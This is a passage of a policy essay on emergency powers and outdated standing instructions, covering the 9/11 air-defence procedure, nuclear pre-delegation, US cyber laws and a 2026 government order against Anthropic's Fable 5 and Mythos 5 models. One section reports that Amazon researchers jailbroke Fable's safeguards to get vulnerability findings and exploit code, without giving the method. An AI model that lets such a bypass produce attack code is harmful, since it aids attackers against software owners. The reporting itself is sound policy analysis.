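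DCOD's *Rapport annuel consolidé 2025 de l'ENISA* (2026), a summary of ENISA's annual report, counts 145 support services in 2025. They included 23 exercises and 75 penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Public administrations received just over 40 percent of the preparedness services. Since ENISA took charge of the reserve only in August, some of this work probably came from an earlier support programme.

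The total also includes 16 incident retainers, which are contracts that keep responders on call. DCOD describes these as activated after incidents, but 16 might be the number of contracts signed rather than attacks handled. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the reserve would cope with a large attack.

Conversion still has advantages. Responders learn how public networks are built before they have to defend one, and officials practise working with the responders. The reserve also produces useful work in a year with few incidents, which should make it easier to justify when budgets are tight. The main risk is that an hour spent on a test in November is not available for an attack in December. ENISA would need to keep some hours back until the end of each contract.

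### What four years of disuse can tell us

The American fund may have gone unused because of good luck, a high threshold or some failure in the arrangement. Luck in the ordinary sense is the least convincing explanation, because serious attacks did happen. But luck may still have played a part if none of them exceeded CISA's normal resources.

How much we can learn from the disuse depends on how often a working power would have been used. If attacks big enough to justify a declaration occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in t years is again e^(−λt). Here t is about 3.9 years, from the law's passage to 30 September 2025.

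A useless power, which no secretary would ever invoke however bad the attack, is certain to remain unused, while a working one remains unused with probability p = e^(−λt). Someone who began by thinking a power equally likely to be useless or working, and then saw it go unused, should put the chance that it is useless at 1 ÷ (1 + p).

| How often a working power would come into use | Chance of no use by September 2025 | Chance of no use in all seven years | Chance that the power is useless, starting from 50% |
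|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Once in 2 years | 14% | 3% | 87% |
| Once in 10 years | 68% | 50% | 60% |
| Once in 50 years | 93% | 87% | 52% |

If Congress meant the power for a once-in-ten-years attack, four years without a declaration are very weak evidence against it, and a good power would still have an even chance of expiring unused. If Congress expected a declaration most years, the disuse is strong evidence against it. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote about a run of attacks in "recent months", which suggests that it expected fairly regular use, but the second test it wrote into the bill suggests that it had much rarer attacks in mind.

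The fund paid for no standby contracts. This is better evidence, because the secretary could have signed them at any time without declaring anything, so a high threshold for declarations cannot explain their absence. CISA may have arranged similar contracts from its ordinary budget, in which case the fund was redundant. But the lack of spending and the late plan together suggest that the department did not act as if it would need the fund soon.

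The secretary may also have reasons not to make a declaration when one is justified. A declaration requires the secretary personally to tell Congress during a crisis that the department's existing resources are not enough, and critics will ask why. If staff can be moved from other work, the secretary may prefer to move them quietly instead, even if the other work suffers.

CISA's records could distinguish between these explanations. If the agency turned victims away or kept them waiting because it lacked staff while the fund was full, the arrangement failed. If it helped everyone who asked within a reasonable time, the threshold worked as intended. The law also requires the secretary to assess what resources would be available for a possible declaration. Those assessments, if they exist, should show whether anyone came close to making a declaration.

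Officials could test whether the power works by running an exercise that simulates an attack on several water companies at once. They would time how long it takes to reach the secretary, consult the National Cyber Director, publish the notice and get a contractor to the first victim. If that took three weeks, it would be a clear failure, regardless of why the power had not been used before.

On present evidence, a high threshold and weak preparation both seem to have contributed. Neither is a good reason to abolish the fund, which is cheap to hold. At the 3 percent a year assumed earlier, keeping about $100 million idle costs $3 million a year. If the fund were used once every ten years, it would pay for itself by preventing $30 million of damage each time, a modest sum for an attack of national importance. This assumes officials could spend the money quickly.

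The power expires on 15 November 2028, seven years after the law passed. The deadline for committing the money is 30 September, 46 days earlier. Unless Congress changes one of the dates or provides new money, a secretary who declares a significant incident in October 2028 will have no money in the fund to commit to it.

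## How standing instructions go out of date

The American cyber law had its mismatched dates from the day Congress passed it, but many other standing instructions are sound when officials write them and go wrong later. A *stale directive* is a standing instruction that remains in force after the facts it was based on have changed.

Standing instructions can go out of date when the threat changes, as when a command built to stop foreign bombers has to deal with hijacked airliners. They can also go out of date when technology changes. In 1942 Congress let presidents take over or shut down facilities for "wire communication" in wartime. That meant telephones and telegrams then, but a president today might claim that it covers the internet. An instruction may also name an office or person that no longer exists. Secrecy makes outdated instructions harder to catch, because the people who would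 notice the problem can't see them.

### The hijacking procedure on 11 September 2001

On September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran American air traffic control, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command with Canada, commanded the fighters. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, used tapes and logs to reconstruct how the two worked together that morning. NORAD dated from 1958, and its officers still saw their job as stopping attacks from abroad. The number of alert sites, where armed fighters stand ready to take off, had fallen from 26 at its Cold War peak to seven, each with two fighters.

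The FAA and NORAD had a procedure for hijackings. The pilot would report the hijacking by radio or by setting the plane's transponder, which identifies it on controllers' screens, to code 7500. The controller would tell a supervisor, and the report would go up to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort, and the centre would ask the defence secretary's office for approval. The order would then go down NORAD's chain of command to fighter pilots, who would follow five miles behind the airliner and report what they saw.

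This procedure was reasonable for dealing with hijackers who wanted to land and negotiate. According to the Commission, it depended on three assumptions, all of which were false that morning: that the plane would be easy to identify, that there would be time to go through both chains of command, and that the hijackers would not use the plane as a missile.

The hijackers turned off the transponders on three of the four planes. At about 8:25, a controller in Boston realised that American Airlines Flight 11 had been hijacked. FAA headquarters heard at 8:32, but nobody there asked the Pentagon for fighters. Boston's staff bypassed the procedure and tried to contact the military themselves. They tried an alert site in Atlantic City, unaware that it had closed, and reached NORAD's north-eastern sector just before 8:38. A general told the sector's commander to launch two fighters and get authority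 later. The order to take off came at 8:46, the minute Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center. The military had nine minutes' notice, more than it got for any of the other planes.

The procedure did not cover shooting down an airliner. Officers understood that only the president or the defence secretary could order it, and the order came after the last of the four planes, United Airlines Flight 93, had already crashed.

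| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | Flight 93 crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight back |
| 10:07 | NORAD's north-eastern sector learns of the hijacking |
| 10:10 | Pilots over Washington hear that they have no clearance to shoot |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice-President Cheney authorises fighters to engage a plane reported 80 miles away |
| 10:18–10:20 | President Bush confirms the order by telephone |
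| 10:31 | The order reaches the north-eastern sector by instant message |
| 10:42 | More fighters start taking off from Andrews base under different orders |

The instant message said that pilots could shoot down planes that did not respond. The sector's commander did not pass it on because he did not understand its implications, and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots would, or should, do with it. The pilots' only instruction was to identify each plane's type and tail number. Nobody had told them why they were there, and when their leader saw the Pentagon burning, he suspected a Russian cruise missile. At 10:39 Cheney nevertheless told Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and had already shot down a couple of aircraft.

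The pilots from Andrews, by contrast, could shoot at their leader's discretion. The Secret Service had asked for them outside the military chain of command, and neither Bush nor Cheney knew they were flying. The Pentagon was running a conference call to coordinate the defence, but its operators had trouble with equipment and with finding secure numbers for the FAA. The FAA's representative joined at 10:17 and had neither responsibility for hijackings nor access to senior officials.

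A better procedure would probably not have saved the first tower, because the fighters were 153 miles from New York, but it might have mattered for Flight 93. The Commission estimated that, without the passengers' revolt, the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. NORAD would have had 6 to 16 minutes to find it, get permission and intercept it, but permission did not reach the sector until 10:31.

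Officers who already had permission to shoot could have acted sooner, but they could also have made a terrible mistake. At about 10:30 Cheney again authorised fighters to shoot, this time at an aircraft reported a few miles away that turned out to be a medical helicopter.

### Nuclear orders written in advance

Pre-delegation would have removed the wait for permission. American presidents had used it since the 1950s for nuclear weapons, in case a Soviet attack killed the president or cut off communications.

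President Eisenhower signed a general authorisation in May 1957, and officials then spent more than two years turning it into instructions for commanders. Burr (2001) published a partly censored copy for the National Security Archive, a research institute. Commanders could use nuclear weapons without approval after a nuclear attack on the United States or a submarine missile launch against it. They could also do so if enemy forces attacked a major American force or made a major assault on an area it occupied abroad. This authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor.

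Eisenhower tried to keep the authority narrow. He resisted wording that would have extended it to local commanders, and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. A 1964 White House summary, released to the National Security Archive, describes further limits. A commander had to make every effort to reach the president first, as far as he could without losing the forces under his command. If Soviet troops attacked only American forces overseas, he could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not automatically against Soviet territory. If the United States itself was attacked and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to strike the Soviet Union.

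The instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. If Soviet tanks overran American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could respond with nuclear weapons, which was consistent with NATO's plans at the time. Officials also wrote of "Sino-Soviet forces", as if China and the Soviet Union were a single enemy.

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union and China were open rivals, and the Soviet Union could answer an American strike with enormous destruction. Planners had already revised the main nuclear war plan so that a president could spare a particular country, and in 1967 NATO moved away from an automatic nuclear response. But the instructions to commanders, now code-named Furtherance, did not reflect these changes.

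On 14 October 1968, Defence Secretary Clark Clifford told President Johnson that the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing. The *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record three changes Clifford proposed. Because an attack might be small or accidental, commanders could limit their response and direct it at one country instead of both. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also receive two documents instead of one, the second a guide to nuclear agreements with other countries. National security adviser Walt Rostow said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

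Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, takes the notes to mean that even a conventional or accidental attack would have led to a full strike on both countries. This is hard to reconcile with the 1964 summary, under which an attack on troops overseas did not automatically lead to a strike on Soviet territory. Clifford may have meant only attacks on the United States, but we cannot be sure because the government has censored most of the 1964 instructions.

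The instructions had been reviewed in March 1964, when Johnson approved a revised version that he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, had read it and recommended approval, although he favoured more flexible nuclear planning. Burr cannot explain why the change had to wait until McNamara had left office. According to notes from a briefing in March 1964, if commanders could not reach the president, power would pass to the vice-president, or to McNamara if there was no vice-president. There was no vice-president at the time, because Johnson had succeeded Kennedy, but the law put the Speaker of the House next in line.

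The instructions were secret because Eisenhower's secretary of state feared that allies who learned of them would try to restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. But secrecy also kept outsiders from correcting them. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, and he ignored advice to correct the record. The instructions did not become public until the early 1980s. Sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some pre-delegation still existed, but the government has never confirmed whether it does.

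### Presidential emergency action documents

Eisenhower's administration also began writing *presidential emergency action documents*. These are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials draft in advance, so that a president only has to sign them. Goitein (2024) told a Senate committee in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* that none of these documents has leaked, and that there is no evidence that any administration has shown them to the relevant committees of Congress.

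Other government records describe some early drafts, which would have allowed a president to detain "dangerous persons", suspend the right to challenge detention in court, impose martial law and censor the news. According to the Brennan Center, one draft would have stopped publication of the Federal Register, where emergency declarations now appear.

Much less is known about the modern drafts. The Brennan Center used a freedom of information request to obtain 500 pages about reviews that George W. Bush's staff carried out in 2004, 2006 and 2008, but the archive withheld another 6,000. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reports that officials added eight documents, bringing the total to 56, and apparently withdrew none. At least one concerned the 1942 power over wire communication. In June 2008 government lawyers were revising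 another because of a recent Supreme Court ruling, probably the one that gave prisoners at Guantánamo Bay the right to challenge their detention.

There were still 56 documents in 2017, when the Trump administration was reviewing them. So the drafts are not forgotten, but the people who review them work for the president who might use them, which gives them a reason to add powers that could be useful and little reason to remove any.

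An outdated draft order is less dangerous than an outdated pre-delegated one, because the draft has no effect until a president signs it. But the president would probably sign it in the first hours of a catastrophe, with little time to check whether the legal reasoning still holds. The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter limits on emergency powers and has had to work from fragmentary evidence, so the current texts may be milder than it fears. A bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2020 would be a modest way to find out, since it would require presidents to show the documents to congressional committees, but not to the public.

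### How CISA closed ten old directives

CISA, the American cyber agency, has had more success clearing out old instructions. In January 2026 it closed ten emergency directives it had issued to civilian federal agencies between 2019 and 2024, the most it had ever closed at once. It had first reviewed every active directive, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026).

Seven of the ten orders required agencies to fix particular software flaws. CISA now lists those flaws in a public catalogue, and a standing directive requires agencies to deal with everything on the list, so the seven orders had become redundant. The other three concerned tampering with internet address records, the compromise of SolarWinds software and the theft of Microsoft's corporate email. CISA said these three had achieved their aims and their requirements no longer matched current risks and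 practices.

By law, CISA must keep emergency directives in force for as short a time as possible. The oldest had been open for about seven years, and the standing directive behind the catalogue dates from 2021, so several had probably been redundant for a long time. But an old order to install a software update mostly wastes effort. A single standing rule is easier to keep current than ten separate orders. The administration now requires agencies to fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

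The job was also much easier than revising nuclear orders. CISA had published and numbered the directives, and most dealt with a specific flaw, so officials could check whether agencies had fixed it.

### Useful powers that lapse

A power can also end while people still need it. Two American laws expired on 30 September 2025, when Congress failed to agree on a budget and the government shut down.

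The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from legal liability when they share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) reports that after the act expired, Congress restored it on 12 November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026. It then expired again for four days, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). A stopgap budget law has since extended it to 11 December 2026.

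Most members of both parties support the law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) names Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants to address free speech concerns first, as the main obstacle to a long renewal. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

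Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on information sharing. The Department of Homeland Security had said it would keep its sharing platform running. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February renewal also applied retroactively from the original expiry date. However, a company deciding whether to report an attack in October 2025 could not have known that the renewal would be retroactive.

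The lack of visible harm is weak evidence that such gaps are safe, because the two lapses lasted only about 46 days in all. If a major cyber emergency happens once in ten years on average, the chance of one occurring during those 46 days is about 1 percent.

Another lapse might do more damage, because more now depends on the law. The Treasury's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, brings companies and agencies together to find and fix software flaws quickly as AI systems improve. Industry groups, which benefit from the law's protections, told House leaders that a lapse would put the whole programme at risk.

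The other law was the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other work and finance production needed for national defence. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so the law was not in force during the fighting in the Gulf War.

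The second lapse of the Defense Production Act lasted from October to November 2025. The government had announced plans to buy 10 percent of the minerals company Trilogy Metals, but the company said the deal would not close until Congress renewed the Act, as Inside Government Contracts reported. Congress then extended the Act to January 2026 and later to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a bill the Service has analysed, would add five years.

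### Which remedies work?

The Defense Production Act also provides the best evidence for expiry dates. When it first came up for renewal in 1953, Congress had to decide which wartime powers it still wanted. It kept three of the act's seven parts and let four expire, including the powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages.

Expiry dates limit a power much less when its holder can renew it alone, as US presidents can with national emergencies. In 2022, Goitein put the average length of those emergencies at close to ten years.

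Expiry dates should also reflect the harm an accidental lapse would do. Letting a power to seize property lapse by default protects people from its misuse, whereas letting legal protection lapse for companies that report cyberattacks mainly discourages them from reporting. Congress could let protections like these continue for a fixed period while it debates changes, and keep strict expiry dates for powers to coerce. Some parts of the Defense Production Act already have no expiry date, including the law on reviewing foreign investments. Congress could also avoid setting expiry dates at the end of the budget year, when an unrelated dispute is most likely to delay a vote.

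Scheduled reviews have a mixed record. CISA removed ten directives in its review, but Bush's staff apparently added emergency documents without removing any. The 1964 review of the nuclear instructions left in place a danger that the 1968 review corrected. None of these cases includes similar, unreviewed instructions for comparison, so they can show only that a review sometimes finds a problem.

Instructions would be easier to review if each came with a list of its assumptions. The three assumptions that the 9/11 Commission identified in the hijacking procedure could have been listed with it years earlier. By the late 1990s NORAD had considered that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, which was reason enough to question the assumption that hijackers would want to land.

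There is less evidence that making someone responsible for a standing instruction helps. The FAA had a designated hijack coordinator, yet its headquarters never asked for the fighter jets. However, the coordinator's job was to carry out the procedure, and someone also needs to keep it up to date. CISA was responsible for keeping its own directives up to date, which may be why it eventually closed them.

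The owners named in standing instructions also need updating as governments reorganise. In September 2026 Trump amended a 2012 order on emergency preparedness so that the Interior and Energy departments could each use certain energy powers under the Defense Production Act, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). He had also revised these assignments earlier that year. In November the White House announced that it would put its cyber teams under two different councils, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Any response plan that names the old teams will need changing. Naming an office is safer than naming a person, but it is worth naming a lawful substitute too, because an office can be vacant, as the vice-presidency was in 1964.

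Exercises can reveal practical faults that a paper review would miss. If the FAA and the Pentagon had regularly practised a joint call, they would probably have discovered the problem with secure telephone numbers. A test call to every alert site would have shown that the one in Atlantic City had closed.

But an exercise can also be based on a mistaken assumption. Before 2001, NORAD practised responding to aircraft used as weapons, but its planners assumed that the plane would come from abroad, which would leave time to identify it and launch fighters. Someone who had not helped to write the air defence plans might have designed an exercise in which the plane took off inside the United States, for example from Boston.

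## When it is unclear who may act

The order to shoot down airliners on 11 September 2001 came too late, but officers knew whose order they needed. In 2026, American officials and AI companies argued over whether anyone had the legal power to give certain orders.

Authority can be unclear in four ways:

- **No one has the power.** In June 2026 no American law expressly let an official take a dangerous AI model off the market.
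- **Several bodies have it.** Each may wait for the others to act, or undo what they have done.
- **Someone has a power made for another purpose.** The official then has to argue that an old law fits a new problem.
- **Someone can only ask.** The official depends on the other side agreeing.

A president can settle an overlap between departments by putting one of them in charge, but only a legislature can create a missing power. An emergency can involve more than one of these problems, as the American government's order against the AI company Anthropic did.

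### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for testing such models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the order includes a clause saying nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

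A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive raised it with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

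At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says he did not explain the security concern in any detail.

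Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both sides of the dispute over the order. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. In his account, the order was a reluctant last resort.

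Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Before Fable's release, testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading company could release a model.

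Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

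Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised an open letter against the order, reached a similar view. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that Mythos could search an enormous program for hours and then write complete working attacks. Amazon did not claim to have made Fable do that. Anthropic's description of the danger is more convincing on the public evidence, though the government may have had information it did not release.

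The order was also poorly matched to the government's stated concern. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. And the jailbreak affected Fable, while Mythos already had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

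BIS imposes such requirements through "is informed" letters, which are confidential and take effect immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need. It had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

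Both grounds apply only if something counts as an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, while the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers.

The government could argue that a model's answers are themselves exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Commerce could also argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because users can train another model on its answers, which is called *distillation*. It could point to Anthropic's own complaint that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way.

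Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds these arguments strained. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The regulations also exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is a similarly indirect way of extracting a technology. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole in his letter and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

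BIS had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on BIS's website. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Finally, the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian nurse and a Russian officer.

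The case against the order seems stronger, at least for ordinary users. The government would have had a better case for controlling the weights. Such controls would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it might have needed to fix the jailbreak.

It is also unclear whether sanctions law would have worked. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under IEEPA, the law behind the tariffs. But IEEPA protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. No department clearly had all the power the government wanted, though each had part of it.

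A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the order a week later, so there was no longer a ban for a judge to suspend.

### How the order ended

Commerce and Anthropic held intense daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

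By then, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to work on a voluntary standard for the industry.

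The new classifier applied to every user, whatever their nationality. Export law let Commerce control who could use the model, but Commerce apparently wanted a safer model, and it had to bargain for that.

The official reasons for lifting the export restrictions do not give other developers a test they could apply to their own models. Commerce cited its evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

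Anthropic has started drafting such a test with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could find it, and how easily they could turn it into an attack. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first, since other models could do the same work. But Anthropic proposed the test after the dispute, and regulators would want to set their own test.

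### What allies and defenders lost

Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Its sudden removal stunted their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). American organisations that defend critical infrastructure waited two weeks to regain access. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still negotiating wider access for domestic and foreign partners.

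Fable had been available for only three days when it disappeared, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Stamos thought that losing an established model such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the same way would have caused serious failures at companies around the world, because most had not tested a substitute. Niels Provos, a security engineer, had concluded that companies now needed a backup model they could download and run themselves.

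Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". Europeans and Canadians were already trying to rely less on American technology, and the order gave them a vivid example of the risk.

The order also conflicted with the administration's own security policy. In a memorandum issued a week earlier, the president had told national security agencies to ensure that no company could cut off an AI system they depended on. Commerce then forced a company to cut off America's allies from a system they depended on. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A review might have exposed the conflict, though it would have taken time.

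### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Four months earlier, the government had wanted Anthropic to allow more uses of Claude, its AI model. The company's contract with the Defense Department did not allow Claude to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if he did not.

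The Defense Production Act lets the president give government orders priority, require a company to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands.

| Demand | Government's argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | Officials regularly use priority orders, including for software | Little |
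| Supply Claude without the contract's limits on use | It is the same product on different terms, and the president may allocate services on any conditions he thinks necessary | Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of the service it sells |
| Retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions | The Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | This looks like a new product, and forcing a company to make it may violate its freedom of speech |

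Hegseth probably wanted the change in contract terms, which is the hardest of the three to judge. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. But officials have barely used that power since the Korean War, apart from redirecting medical supplies during COVID-19, and by default the regulations let a company refuse orders for goods or services that it does not supply.

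James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that if Congress had meant to force companies to supply products they do not normally make, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling, issued four days before Hegseth's ultimatum, strengthened that argument by showing again that the justices distrust broad readings of vague economic powers.

Retraining would have been even harder to justify. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. But the FBI had relied on a much weaker law than the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows some compulsion.

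Anthropic could have complied under protest and asked a court to block the order within days. But Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. The department also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country needed its product badly enough to compel the company to provide it.

The Act would be less useful in an emergency that required a company to stop providing a service. The power to allocate services might extend to limiting who receives them, but a court could reasonably doubt that Congress intended it for shutting a service down. Priority orders seem more useful, since they could get investigators computing time or technical help ahead of other customers.

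### Requests backed by a threat

An official needs no special legal power to make a request, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product may not feel free to refuse.

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. The administration approved a general release on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a right-leaning one, describes much the same thing.

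In August the administration completed, but did not publish, the testing framework that the executive order required. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out of it because they knew too little about it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the framework was still secret in October and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

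The most sensitive request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

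HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the NSA wanted only small, clearly defined teams to continue, in close coordination with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) cites a Reuters report that all three companies had paused. Google had almost entirely stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic had been holding back since October.

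In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, promptly reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings. They defended the testing that found the weaknesses and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding them too. The statement did not mention a pause. It reads like an objection to one, but the companies could still have agreed to pause.

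There are good reasons to handle such a discovery quietly. Publishing the details could help attackers before banks and governments change their systems, and the NSA understands the subject better than any other agency. VandeHei calls the cooperation smart and proactive. The NSA also warned the public on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected.

But a request binds only the people who agree to it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to make security decisions based on "whisper networks". He wrote that Ethereum's safety now depended on trusting that the laboratories were not hiding attacks.

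The NSA is considering firmer rules, according to The Block. People doing sensitive cryptography research at AI companies would need security clearances, and the agency would see important findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would become binding, how anyone would enforce them or which agency would be responsible.

### Are vague powers usefully flexible?

Congress cannot foresee every emergency, and on 12 June officials believed they faced one. If Sacks was right about the danger, waiting for a new law would have been reckless. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the June order may have been legitimate.

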